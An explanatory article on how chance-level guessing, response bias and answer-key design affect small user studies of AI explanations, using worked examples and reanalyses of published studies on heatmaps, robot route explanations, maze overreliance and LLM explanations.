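# Chance-level success in small user studies of AI explanations: how guessing hides or inflates effects

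## User studies of AI explanations and the place of guessing in them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it will behave in situations they have not seen. To find out whether an explanation works, researchers can run a user study in which they show participants the explanation and then ask them questions about the AI, very often multiple-choice ones. A participant who has understood nothing will still get some of these questions right by luck. In a study with a few dozen participants and a handful of questions each, lucky answers can change the result.

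Most explanation methods are never tested in a user study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a test on people in only 128 of them, or 0.7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because a keyword search misses studies that the abstract does not mention. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which they cite, still put it at only one in five.

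### What an explanation is, and what to measure about it

AI explanations in user studies take several forms. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, such as pixels, words or a stretch of a curve. A text explanation describes the AI's reasons or its next move in a sentence or two. A counterfactual example shows a slightly changed input that would have led to a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income. When the AI is an agent, a program that acts step by step in a game or a building, researchers also cut together short videos of its behaviour. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that the most common explanations were those that score the importance of each input feature, as heatmaps do.

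The easiest thing to measure is whether people like an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a seven-point scale, and also tested whether they could predict the system's behaviour. The ratings were a poor guide to how accurately participants predicted. For explanations of text classifications, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy between a loss of 2.9 percentage points and a gain of 5.2. That range is compatible with no relationship, though, as Hase and Bansal point out, it does not prove that there is none.

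Other studies found similar gaps. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed 100 people four types of explanation of agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pacman. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how many questions they got right. In Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* (2021), one type of summary video led to clearly more correct answers than another, but participants were about equally satisfied with both. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues more generally that almost any explanation, unless it is obviously false, will raise satisfaction when the comparison group gets none.

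Ratings sometimes match how well an explanation works. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), one group rated written directions through a maze and another group followed them, and the directions with higher ratings also produced shorter routes. But nobody can know in advance whether a given set of ratings will match performance. Rong and colleagues conclude from their review that explanations tend to raise people's sense of understanding, while tests of actual understanding give mixed results. Researchers who want to measure actual understanding therefore have to set a task with right and wrong answers, and participants can usually get some of those answers right by guessing.

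### The tasks

In **forward simulation**, participants predict what the AI will output or do for a given input. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed people a curve with a heatmap laid over it and asked, "Which class will the AI assign to this curve?" The options were A and B. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) draws on a game version of this task, in which people predicted 14 times which of four map quadrants an agent would attack next.

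In forward simulation, some explanations reveal the answer. If an explanation includes the AI's predicted probability, participants can read the output from it. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. Baer and colleagues used a heatmap that marked the decisive part of the curve but did not show whether it contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), so participants still had to look at the curve.

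In **counterfactual simulation**, participants predict the AI's output on an edited version of an input whose output they already know. One of Hase and Bansal's items began with a film review that the model had classified as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version replaced "pretty much sucks" with "mostly just bothers" and "has" with "looks", and the model still classified it as positive. Three of six answers were right before participants saw an explanation, and five of six were right afterwards. Hase and Bansal present the item as an illustration of how an explanation can help. It also illustrates the problem with guessing, because six coin-flippers would average three right answers and would get at least five about one time in nine.

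In a third kind of task, participants **choose the better agent**. Amitai and Amir showed people videos of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and asked which agent played better. Each participant judged three pairs. Similar tasks offer more options. Towers and colleagues asked participants which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing, and in *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants picked which of three short videos matched a summary of an agent's behaviour.

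In a **best-path task**, participants pick or judge the best route, plan or trajectory. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), a robot had to deliver a package in a building, and every route traded off travel time, collision risk and intrusion on people. Participants judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best one for a given set of priorities, which it was in half of the scenarios. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) reports a similar task in which people rated a robot's route as optimal or suboptimal, but they could pass if they were still unsure after an explanation.

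The usual score on all of these tasks is raw accuracy, the share of questions that a participant answers correctly, lucky guesses included.

### Conditions and controls

A raw accuracy of 60 percent means little without something to compare it with. Researchers therefore run several versions of a study, called conditions, which ideally differ only in the explanation participants get. Baer and colleagues used four conditions, in which the heatmaps overlapped 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent with the part of the curve that determined the class.

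In a no-explanation control, participants do the same task without any explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for instance, 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not. Without such a control, a study can show which of two explanations did better but not whether either one helped.

In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants predicted the AI's output correctly about 70 percent of the time before seeing any explanations, on a task with two options. The expected score for people who get nothing from an explanation is therefore not always one divided by the number of options. A reader who saw only the scores from after the explanations would have credited the explanations with all of that accuracy. The control is imperfect, however, because the same people served as control and test group, and before the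 second round they went through the same learning examples again, now with explanations. Some of any improvement could come from seeing the examples twice. A separate group that saw the examples twice without explanations would have settled whether it did.

A user study can show each person only one condition (a between-participant design) or several or all of the conditions (a within-participant design). Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55 percent of studies were between-participant, around 30 percent were within-participant, and about 15 percent mixed the two.

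The between-participant design keeps people from carrying over what they learned in one condition to the next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) notes that it also adds noise, because some people are better at the task and one condition may get more of them. A within-participant design removes much of that noise by comparing each person with themselves, so it can use fewer people. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the 20 participants each answered six questions on each of two ways of summarising what a team of agents does. Half started with one and half with the other.

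Swapping the order this way balances practice effects between two explanations. It works less well with a no-explanation control, because participants can't unlearn an explanation they have already seen. *CoAX* (2026) dealt with this by never putting the no-explanation condition in the second session.

### Three statistical ideas

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same average score, even if they get the same explanation. Researchers use p-values, confidence intervals and power to judge how seriously to take a difference. The study by Baer and colleagues, with about 50 participants in each condition, has usable figures for all three.

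A **p-value** is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not actually differ. Participants averaged 69.0 percent with fully correct heatmaps and 54.4 percent with 70-percent-correct ones. The p-value for that drop was about 0.0001, so if heatmap quality made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur in roughly one study out of 8,000. Between the fully correct and the 85-percent-correct heatmaps, the drop was 6.6 points and the p-value was 0.059, or about one in 17. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the larger drop is significant and the smaller one is not. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the two explanations are equally good.

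A **confidence interval** gives a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The procedure for computing a 95 percent interval would capture the true difference in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For the comparison with the 85-percent-correct heatmaps, the interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. The slightly wrong heatmaps may therefore have done serious damage or none, and Baer and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. Someone who looked only at the p-value might have made the much stronger claim that small errors in a heatmap are harmless.

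**Power** is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Baer and colleagues planned for 80 percent power to detect a difference of 8.6 points, so even if their assumptions held, one such study in five would miss a difference of that size. They assumed that scores would have a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 17.3 points. The actual standard deviations were 23.7 points with the fully correct heatmaps and 17.9 with the 85-percent-correct ones. With those figures, the same calculation gives a power of about two in three.

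### A running example

Suppose a researcher has developed two types of explanation, A and B, for the behaviour of a delivery robot. Twenty participants see explanation A and another twenty see explanation B. Everyone then answers the same ten questions, predicting in each which of four routes the robot will take. The study uses a forward simulation task and a between-participant design, and its size is not unusual for the field.

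A participant who has learned nothing and picks one of the four routes at random has a one in four chance of answering each question correctly. Over ten questions, such guessers average 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.4. Slightly more than half of them will get two or three right, about one in 18 will get none, and about one in 13 will get five or more. If all twenty participants in a condition were guessing, one or two would typically answer at least half the questions correctly, and their scores alone would not show that they had guessed.

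The researcher would like to conclude that people understand the robot better with explanation A than with B, and to say by how much. They would probably also like to say that A is better than no explanation, but they would need a third group with no explanation to show that.

Guessing can hide a real difference between two explanations. If explanation A is better than explanation B, participants who saw B will know fewer of the answers and guess more often. They therefore get more answers right by luck, which brings the two groups' average scores closer together. Luck also makes individual scores vary more, so the remaining difference is harder to detect.

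Guessing can also make two explanations appear to differ when they do not. If neither explanation taught participants anything, one group of twenty would still score higher than the other by luck, and occasionally the gap would be large enough to be mistaken for a real effect. An explanation can also raise scores without either luck or understanding. If explanation A only draws attention to the shortest route on the map, and the robot takes that route in six of the ten questions, participants who saw A will score well above the chance score of 2.5 without having understood why the robot chooses its routes.

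## What score counts as chance

The chance score of 25 percent in the delivery-robot example is based on **uniform guessing**, the assumption that a participant who does not know the answer is equally likely to pick any of the k options. Such a participant gets 1/k of the questions right on average.

Assuming that participants guess uniformly is convenient because the chance level then depends only on how many options are right, not on which ones. With one right answer among k options, guessers average 1/k. With m right answers, they average m/k. A four-option question that accepts either of two equally good routes therefore has a chance level of 50 percent.

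But people who do not know an answer may well not choose uniformly. They may lean towards "yes", the first option or whatever looks most plausible, and sometimes they can work out part of the answer without any explanation.

### Habits, answer keys and eliminated options

Response bias is a tendency to pick some answer options more often than others, whatever the question. An answer key is unbalanced if some options are right more often than others. Neither shifts the average score by itself, but together they can shift it a long way. For someone whose choices have nothing to do with the question, the expected score is

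g = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ,

where qⱼ is the probability that the participant picks option j and pⱼ is the share of questions on which option j is right. If either all the q's or all the p's equal 1/k, the sum is 1/k.

Suppose each question about the robot offers four routes of different lengths, and participants who know nothing pick the shortest one 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Their average score depends on how often the shortest route is right. If it is right in a quarter of the questions, they score 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 25 percent. If it is right in six questions out of ten, they score 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 46 percent. If it is right in only one out of ten, they score 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 16 percent.

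The answer key has to be balanced on whatever feature participants are likely to guess by, such as the length of a route. Shuffling the options so that A, B, C and D are each correct equally often keeps the average score from being skewed by people who favour A, but not by people who favour short routes, because they can find the short route under any letter.

Participants can also raise their score by ruling options out before they guess. Suppose that in half of the questions, the map shows a locked door on two of the four routes. A participant who discards those two and picks at random between the rest will average 50 percent on these questions and 25 percent on the others, or 37.5 percent overall. The chance level should include the extra 12.5 points, because participants can see the doors without an explanation. If participants could discard routes only because they had learned from the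 explanation that the robot avoids crowds, the extra points would reflect partial understanding, and a researcher who counted them as chance would miss a real effect.

### Succeeding without the explanation

In forward simulation, participants can often do well by solving the AI's task themselves. Someone predicting how a model will classify a film review can decide whether the review is positive and answer accordingly. Hase and Bansal's text model classified about 81 percent of its test reviews correctly, so on a random sample of them, a participant who always recognised the true sentiment would have predicted the model's output about 81 percent of the time while knowing nothing about the model.

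Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing their test items. They used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the model had classified half of each correctly. A participant who always answers with the true label is therefore right on exactly half of the items. So is one who always answers "positive", because the model classified half of the items as positive. For counterfactual simulation, they chose edited inputs that each had a 50 percent chance of leaving the model's output unchanged, so a participant who always answers "no change" can also expect to be right half the time. They used a screening test to check that participants understood the balancing.

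Balancing only deals with strategies the researcher has thought of. Participants in the forward simulation test had studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, and could have picked up patterns from them. In the first round, before anyone saw an explanation, accuracy averaged 62.7 percent for film reviews and 70.7 percent for a second task, in which the model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both figures are well above the 50 percent that the balancing would suggest.

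The study's 32 students tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data. Only two changes from the first round were statistically significant. LIME, which lists the features with the largest estimated effect on the output, raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points, give or take 8.8. A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. A combination of several methods added 0.3 points on the census data. If the people who saw it started near the average, they ended at about 71 percent, which is 21 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing but almost unchanged from the first round.

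Hase and Bansal also made participants answer every item. If participants had been allowed to skip items, an explanation that helps with only a few inputs could have scored well. However, requiring every answer also means the data contain more guesses.

### Best-path tasks

In a best-path task, the obvious habit is to pick the route that looks shortest. A participant who always does this scores the share of questions on which that route is right. This will often exceed 1/k, because most planners are designed to limit time, energy or distance. In the running example, where the robot takes the shortest route in six of ten questions, the participant would score 60 percent.

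In the delivery-robot study in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, participants judged whether the robot's route was the best one for their priorities, which they received as a price list, for example one dollar per second of travel time. The study had 16 price lists with three scenarios each. The robot's route was the best one in half of the scenarios, so always saying yes, always saying no and flipping a coin would each average 50 percent over the full set. But each participant judged only the three scenarios for one price list, and three scenarios can't be split evenly between yes and no. A participant who always said yes would have scored 67 percent if two of the three routes were the best ones and 33 percent if only one was. These differences largely average out over 99 participants, but they make individual scores a poor guide to who understood the robot.

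A participant who accepts the robot's route whenever it looks shortest would score (a + 1 − b) / 2, where a is the share of best routes that look shortest and b is the share of other routes that do. This score is 50 percent only if a and b are equal. If a is 60 percent and b is 40 percent, it is 60 percent. The robot planned its wrong routes from randomly chosen priorities, so a and b may not have differed much over the whole set, but they could have differed a lot for a participant whose price list made time expensive.

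The study had a no-explanation control group that could use the same habit. Both groups saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also read which alternatives the robot had rejected, and what each would have gained and lost. According to the paper's regression, a typical control participant was right about 68 percent of the time when the route was the best one and 44 percent when it was not, which suggests a lean towards "yes". With explanations, the figures were about 89 and 75 percent. The averages are 56 percent without explanations and 82 percent with them, a large improvement by any of the baselines above. The probability of being right therefore rose by a factor of about one and a half. The paper says explanations made people 3.8 times more likely to be correct because it reports a ratio of odds (the probability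 of being right divided by the probability of being wrong).

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had participants find the way out of a maze with four possible exits, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. Uniform guessing gives 25 percent on both accuracy and the study's main measure, overreliance, which is the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a participant accepts. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided two-option tasks because blind guessers would have agreed with a wrong AI half of the time, making real overreliance harder to see.

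For accuracy, though, 25 percent is far too low a baseline. The AI was right in 80 percent of the mazes, so a participant who always followed its suggestion would score 80 percent, with an overreliance of 100 percent. An accuracy of 70 percent would be almost three times the score of blind guessing but still worse than accepting every suggestion. In pilot tests people averaged 83.5 percent. Someone who solves mazes at that rate and ignores the AI makes a mistake in 16.5 percent of them. If those mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong exits, this person will choose the same exit as a wrong AI only about 5.5 percent of the time.

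In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a baseline for studies of this kind. It is the higher of the two scores people would get by always following the AI or always following their own judgement. For the mazes, this is roughly 83.5 percent. Only a higher score shows that people and AI did better together than either would have done alone.

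Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's mistakes about evenly across mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that path length did not give the mistakes away. This does not determine what a participant would score by always choosing the nearest-looking exit, which depends on how often the nearest exit is the true one. The main result does not depend on that score, because the comparison group saw the AI's suggestion without the highlighted path and could use the same shortcuts. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

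In a study of trajectory explanations, the chance score was 50 percent, but it could easily be mistaken for 25 because participants chose from four options. Deshmukh and colleagues' (2023) explanation method traces an agent's decision back to a group of the runs, or trajectories, on which the agent trained. If removing the group changes the decision, the method attributes the decision to it. The original user study had 10 participants, and Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 20 in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. Participants saw the agent's move in one cell of a small grid, together with four trajectories, and picked the one that best explained the move. Two of the four came from the attributed group and either counted as correct, so uniform guessing gives 50 percent.

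Participants chose one of the two about 72.5 percent of the time, averaged over two cells of the grid, which would be 29 of 40 answers. This result looks very strong if chance is 25 percent, but moderate if chance is 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, guessing would produce a score at least this high only about once in 300 attempts if all 40 answers were independent. They were not, because there were only two questions. Everyone who shares a habit, such as choosing the shortest trajectory, gets the same score of 0, 50 or 100 percent on two questions, and recruiting more people would not fix that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concluded that they did not have enough evidence to say that people can identify the right trajectories.

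The answer key may also have contained a mistake. One of the two wrong options was a trajectory drawn at random from the whole set, so it could have belonged to the attributed group. For one of the two cells, that group had 8 of what appear to have been 60 trajectories, so the probability was somewhat more than one in ten. If this happened, three of the four options were defensible, and participants guessing uniformly at random would have chosen one of them 75 percent of the time.

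Participants also marked every trajectory they thought explained the move, and about 63 percent of the time they identified all the attributed ones. The chance level depends on whether that figure includes answers that also marked other trajectories. Someone who ticks each box on a coin flip will include both attributed trajectories one time in four, but will tick exactly those two only one time in 16. Either way, 63 percent is further from chance than the headline figure of 72.5 percent.

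### When the AI is right half of the time

In many studies, participants see an AI's answer and decide whether to accept it. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a participant who accepts every answer scores 80 percent. Some researchers therefore pick items on which the AI is right exactly half the time.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school and could therefore follow an explanation, but should rarely be able to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces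 before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

Accepting everything and rejecting everything both score four out of eight. In fact, how often participants accept makes no difference on such a test unless they accept right answers more often than wrong ones:

accuracy = 50% + (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / 2.

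The published figures fit this formula to within about one percentage point. The first two rows of the table are hypothetical.

| What participants saw or did | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
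| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than the answer-only group did, and wrong answers about as often. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points with the trace and 20.8 points with the arguments for and against, so by this measure the two helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that only the arguments helped and that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

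It is also unclear whether either one helped. Each condition produced about 200 judgements. Even if the judgements were all independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change from 53.8 to 60.4 percent would run from a drop of about 3 points to a gain of about 16. The main text reports no intervals or statistical tests.

False trust, the measure that the study's title refers to, is the share of wrong answers among those a participant accepted. Its own baseline is 50 percent, which is the average for participants who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, whether they accept two answers or all eight. The measure is undefined for someone who rejects every answer, because the number accepted is zero. The observed rates ran from 40.9 percent with arguments for and against to 47.3 percent with the answer alone, so all five groups were within ten percentage points of the baseline.

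### Three baselines and the claims they support

A researcher can compare a result with three scores: the score from blind guessing, the score from the best strategy without the explanation, and the score of a control group that sees no explanation. Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortest route in six of ten questions, people who saw explanation A score 55 percent, and a third group that saw no explanation scores 40 percent.

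Group A scored well above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, but this shows only that participants were not all picking at random. They may have looked at the map, noticed locked doors or preferred short routes, none of which requires an explanation. A comparison with 1/k, the rate expected from guessing among k options, therefore cannot support a claim about an explanation, even when the difference is large and significant.

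*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to define a baseline for the best strategy without the explanation. This baseline is the highest expected score of someone who knows how often each answer is right but has no information about the individual question. On a test with one point per correct answer, it equals the share of questions that have the most common right answer. If "the shortest route" counts as an answer, the baseline for the robot is 60 percent. A true average above 60 percent would show that participants could tell some of the questions apart, because always choosing the shortest route scores only 60 percent. Group A's 55 percent could come entirely from people choosing short routes. It could also come partly from people who understood some of the robot's behaviour and guessed the rest, since participants do not know the answer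 key.

A practical way to set the baseline is to list the simple habits participants might have, score each one on the answer key before the study starts, and use the best score. A higher baseline would be the score a perfect reasoner could get with the map but without the explanation, but Guo and colleagues prove that this would be useless. An explanation is computed from the AI's input and output, so it contains nothing that a perfect reasoner with the same information could not already work out. Explanations can therefore only help people who reason less than perfectly.

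The no-explanation control comes closest to measuring the chance level directly, because its participants answer the study's questions using their own habits and abilities. If the researcher assigned people to groups at random, the 15-point difference between group A and the control estimates the explanation's effect on scores. Of the three comparisons, only this one can support the claim that an explanation helped.

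Higher accuracy than a no-explanation control still does not show that the content of the explanation helped. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps marking the words important to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation (interval 7 to 13), while heatmaps marking random words raised it by 7 points (interval 3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words the heatmap marked. Researchers who want to credit the content also need a control with a meaningless explanation.

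The second and third baselines are most informative together. In the robot study, the control group scored 40 percent, far below the 60 percent that people could get by always choosing the shortest route. Guo and colleagues regard a study as poorly designed if participants without explanations do so badly that an explanation can improve their scores by more than a rational person could gain from all the available information. Even if the robot study is not that extreme, a single sentence telling participants that the robot takes the shortest route six times out of ten could raise their score to 60 percent, which is more than explanation A achieved.

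### Scores below chance

A score below the control group's suggests that the explanation hurt performance. A score below that of the best simple habit is unsurprising, because participants usually don't know which habit would score best. A score below blind guessing is more surprising, because people who guess uniformly at random should not fall below it on average.

A single participant can score below chance through bad luck alone. About one in four uniform guessers will get at most one of the ten questions about the robot right. But if a group of twenty all guess uniformly, their average will fall below 19 percent only about one time in 40, so a lower average suggests a systematic cause. The participants may share a response bias that leads them away from the correct answers, like the people who scored 16 percent because they favoured short routes. They may also have learned something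 false. If an explanation convinces them that the robot saves time when it really avoids crowds, they will be wrong more often than someone who learned nothing. An error in the answer key can have the same effect. In all of these cases, a rival explanation may look good in a comparison only because it didn't lower scores.

A score below 50 percent on a subset of problems is not necessarily below chance. In the answer-only condition of the false-trust study, participants were right 80.0 percent of the time on problems whose answer they said they knew immediately, and 46.7 percent of the time on problems they said they could not solve. Palod and colleagues balanced right and wrong AI answers over each participant's eight problems, but the problems that people could not solve need not have been balanced. If the AI was wrong on more than half of them, someone who accepted most answers would score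 below 50 percent without having been misled by anything.

On a measure of errors, a score below chance is better than guessing. In an exploratory experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 15 people explanations that coloured the AI's path through a maze blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw about three wrong suggestions, so if everyone had guessed uniformly among the four exits, the probability of this result would have been about 1 in 400,000. Participants must therefore have recognised that the AI was wrong, but they need not have solved the maze. The blue line let them rule out one exit, and a blind choice among the other three would have been right only a third of the time.

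## How guessing hides a difference between explanations

Lucky guesses narrow the gap in success rates between a better explanation and a worse one. The amount depends on the chance level and can be calculated with a simple model of test-taking.

### The know-or-guess model

The know-or-guess model assumes that a participant knows the answers to some questions, always gets those right, and guesses on all the others. If s is the knowing share (the share of questions the participant knows) and g is the chance level, the participant is right on all of the s and on a fraction g of the remaining 1 − s:

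raw accuracy = s + (1 − s)g = g + (1 − g)s.

Someone who knows nothing scores g, and someone who knows everything scores 100 percent. In between, each extra percentage point of knowledge adds only 1 − g points to the score, because the participant would have guessed some of the newly learned answers correctly anyway. For two conditions with the same chance level, it follows that

difference in raw accuracy = (1 − g) × difference in knowing share.

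Suppose people who saw explanation A know where the delivery robot will go in 40 percent of the questions, and people who saw explanation B know in 20 percent. If they had to draw the route and could never get it right by luck, they would score 40 and 20 percent. If they choose from four routes and guess when they don't know, they score 55 and 40 percent, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 15. With two routes, they score 70 and 60 percent, a difference of only 10 points.

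The group with less knowledge also gets a larger share of its correct answers by guessing. In an exercise from *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), a student who knows the answer to a four-option question with probability 0.2 answers correctly 40 percent of the time, and half of those correct answers are guesses. A student who knows it with probability 0.8 answers correctly 85 percent of the time, and 6 percent of those correct answers are guesses.

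Under this model, guessing shrinks differences equally everywhere on the scale, so a step from 60 to 80 percent knowledge loses as much as one from 20 to 40. In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) collected 21 ways to score such questions, including several that deduct points for wrong answers, and calculated that the expected score rises linearly with knowledge under all of them.

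The model's weak point is its assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random, which Lord (1974) called "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. Kanzow and colleagues also think that most examinees have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. A participant who can narrow every robot question down to two of the four routes, and guesses between them, will average 50 percent. Under the model, that participant knows a third of the answers, although they are not sure of any. The knowing share is therefore better understood as how far a score has moved from chance towards perfect than as the share of answers someone knows.

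The shrinkage formula also assumes that the questions people learn to answer are as easy to guess as the rest. Suppose that everyone who doesn't know an answer picks the shortest route, which is right in six of the ten questions. An explanation that teaches them two of those six answers adds nothing to their score, because they were already getting both right. An explanation that teaches them two of the other four answers adds 20 points. With g at 60 percent, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points in both cases. An explanation can therefore teach people a good deal without raising their scores if it mainly gives them good reasons for answers they would have picked anyway.

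### Luck and uneven learning

Guessing brings scores closer together and makes them noisier, so a difference between explanations is harder to detect. If scores were exact, the shrinkage would do little harm, because a researcher could see a gap of 10 points as clearly as one of 20.

Suppose everyone who saw explanation A knows four of the ten answers and everyone who saw explanation B knows two. Without guessing, everyone in group A would outscore everyone in group B. If participants guess the answers they don't know, a randomly chosen member of group B outscores a randomly chosen member of group A about 11 percent of the time when each question has four options, and about 21 percent of the time when it has two.

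Guessing adds the most noise when people know little, because they guess more often. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams with five options per question using the know-or-guess model. Scores settled near their expected value with fewer questions for examinees who knew 85 percent of the answers than for those who knew 55 or 25 percent.

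People who see the same explanation rarely learn the same amount from it, though. Suppose explanation A gives each participant a 40 percent chance of working out how the robot chooses its routes, explanation B gives them a 20 percent chance, and everyone else learns nothing. The expected group averages are the same as before, but each average now mixes a few perfect scores with many guesses, which dilute the effect. With only twenty people per group, the result also depends heavily on how many of them happen to work out the robot's method.

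The table gives the approximate power of the robot study under both assumptions.

| Answer format | Expected averages, A and B | Power if everyone in a group learns the same amount | Power if some learn everything and the rest nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing possible | 40% and 20% | 100% | 28% |
| Four options | 55% and 40% | 98% | 26% |
| Two options | 70% and 60% | 64% | 22% |

Moving from two answer options to four makes a large difference if everyone learns the same amount, but hardly any if learning is all or nothing. In the all-or-nothing case, guessing shrinks the gap between learners' and non-learners' scores in the same proportion as the gap between the two groups' average scores, so the difference between the groups stays about as hard to detect. Making the questions harder to guess then won't help much, and researchers need more participants or an explanation that more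 people can follow.

### An experiment with deliberately flawed heatmaps

The heatmap study by Baer and colleagues is useful for examining these effects in real data because it reports the spread of the scores as well as the averages. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers generated curves that wandered at random, added a peak or a valley to each, and let that feature, rather than a real AI, determine the class. The random wandering also produced bumps of about the same size, so participants needed the heatmap to tell which one determined the class. To make a heatmap less correct, the researchers shifted it sideways, partly off the feature.

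The 20 test questions were split evenly between the two classes, so the chance level was 50 percent, whether someone guessed at random or always gave the same answer. The knowing shares in the table come from applying the know-or-guess model to the averages.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean raw accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Knowing share | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
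| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 38% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 25% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 9% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 5% | 2 |

When a question has two options, a difference in knowledge produces only half as large a difference in accuracy, because people who guess are right half the time. The 14.6-point drop in accuracy between the fully correct and the 70-percent-correct heatmaps therefore corresponds to a drop of about 29 points in the share of answers that participants knew rather than guessed.

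The standard deviations show how evenly knowledge was spread within each group. When people guess on 20 two-option questions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The group with the least correct heatmaps had 12.5 points, so luck explains most of the variation in its scores. The group with fully correct heatmaps had 23.7 points. If everyone in that group had known 38 percent of the answers, the standard deviation would have been about 10 points, so some members must have known far more of the answers than others.

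At the other extreme, 38 percent of the group might have known the rule and answered everything correctly while the rest guessed. The standard deviation would then have been about 25.8 points, which is much closer to the observed value but slightly too high. About 20 people would have got at least 80 percent right, and 23 did.

The fit improves with a small change, which is to assume that those 23 people averaged about 92 percent while the other 28 guessed. The mean is then 69 percent and the standard deviation about 23 points. An average of 92 percent is plausible for people who knew the rule, because the random bumps sometimes masked the peak or valley. Baer and colleagues warn that even someone who applied the rule perfectly might have got some curves wrong. So about 45 percent of the group probably learned to predict the AI well, and most of the others learned next to nothing. The scores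 did form two loose clusters, one high and one near chance.

With the 85-percent-correct heatmaps, the standard deviation of 17.9 points lies between what even learning and all-or-nothing learning would produce. This could mean that about 40 percent of the group scored around 80 percent and the rest guessed. If so, about as many people understood the rule as with the fully correct heatmaps, but they applied it less reliably because the heatmap sometimes pointed slightly off target. What participants wrote afterwards supports this, since more people named the right rule with these heatmaps than with the fully correct ones (17 against 14), but only 8 of the 17 scored 80 percent or more, compared with 12 of the 14. Baer and colleagues correctly conclude that less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who predicted accurately, but this does not necessarily mean that fewer people understood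 the rule. The evidence for this interpretation is weak, because many other mixtures of scores have the same average and spread, and the scores in this group did not form clear clusters.

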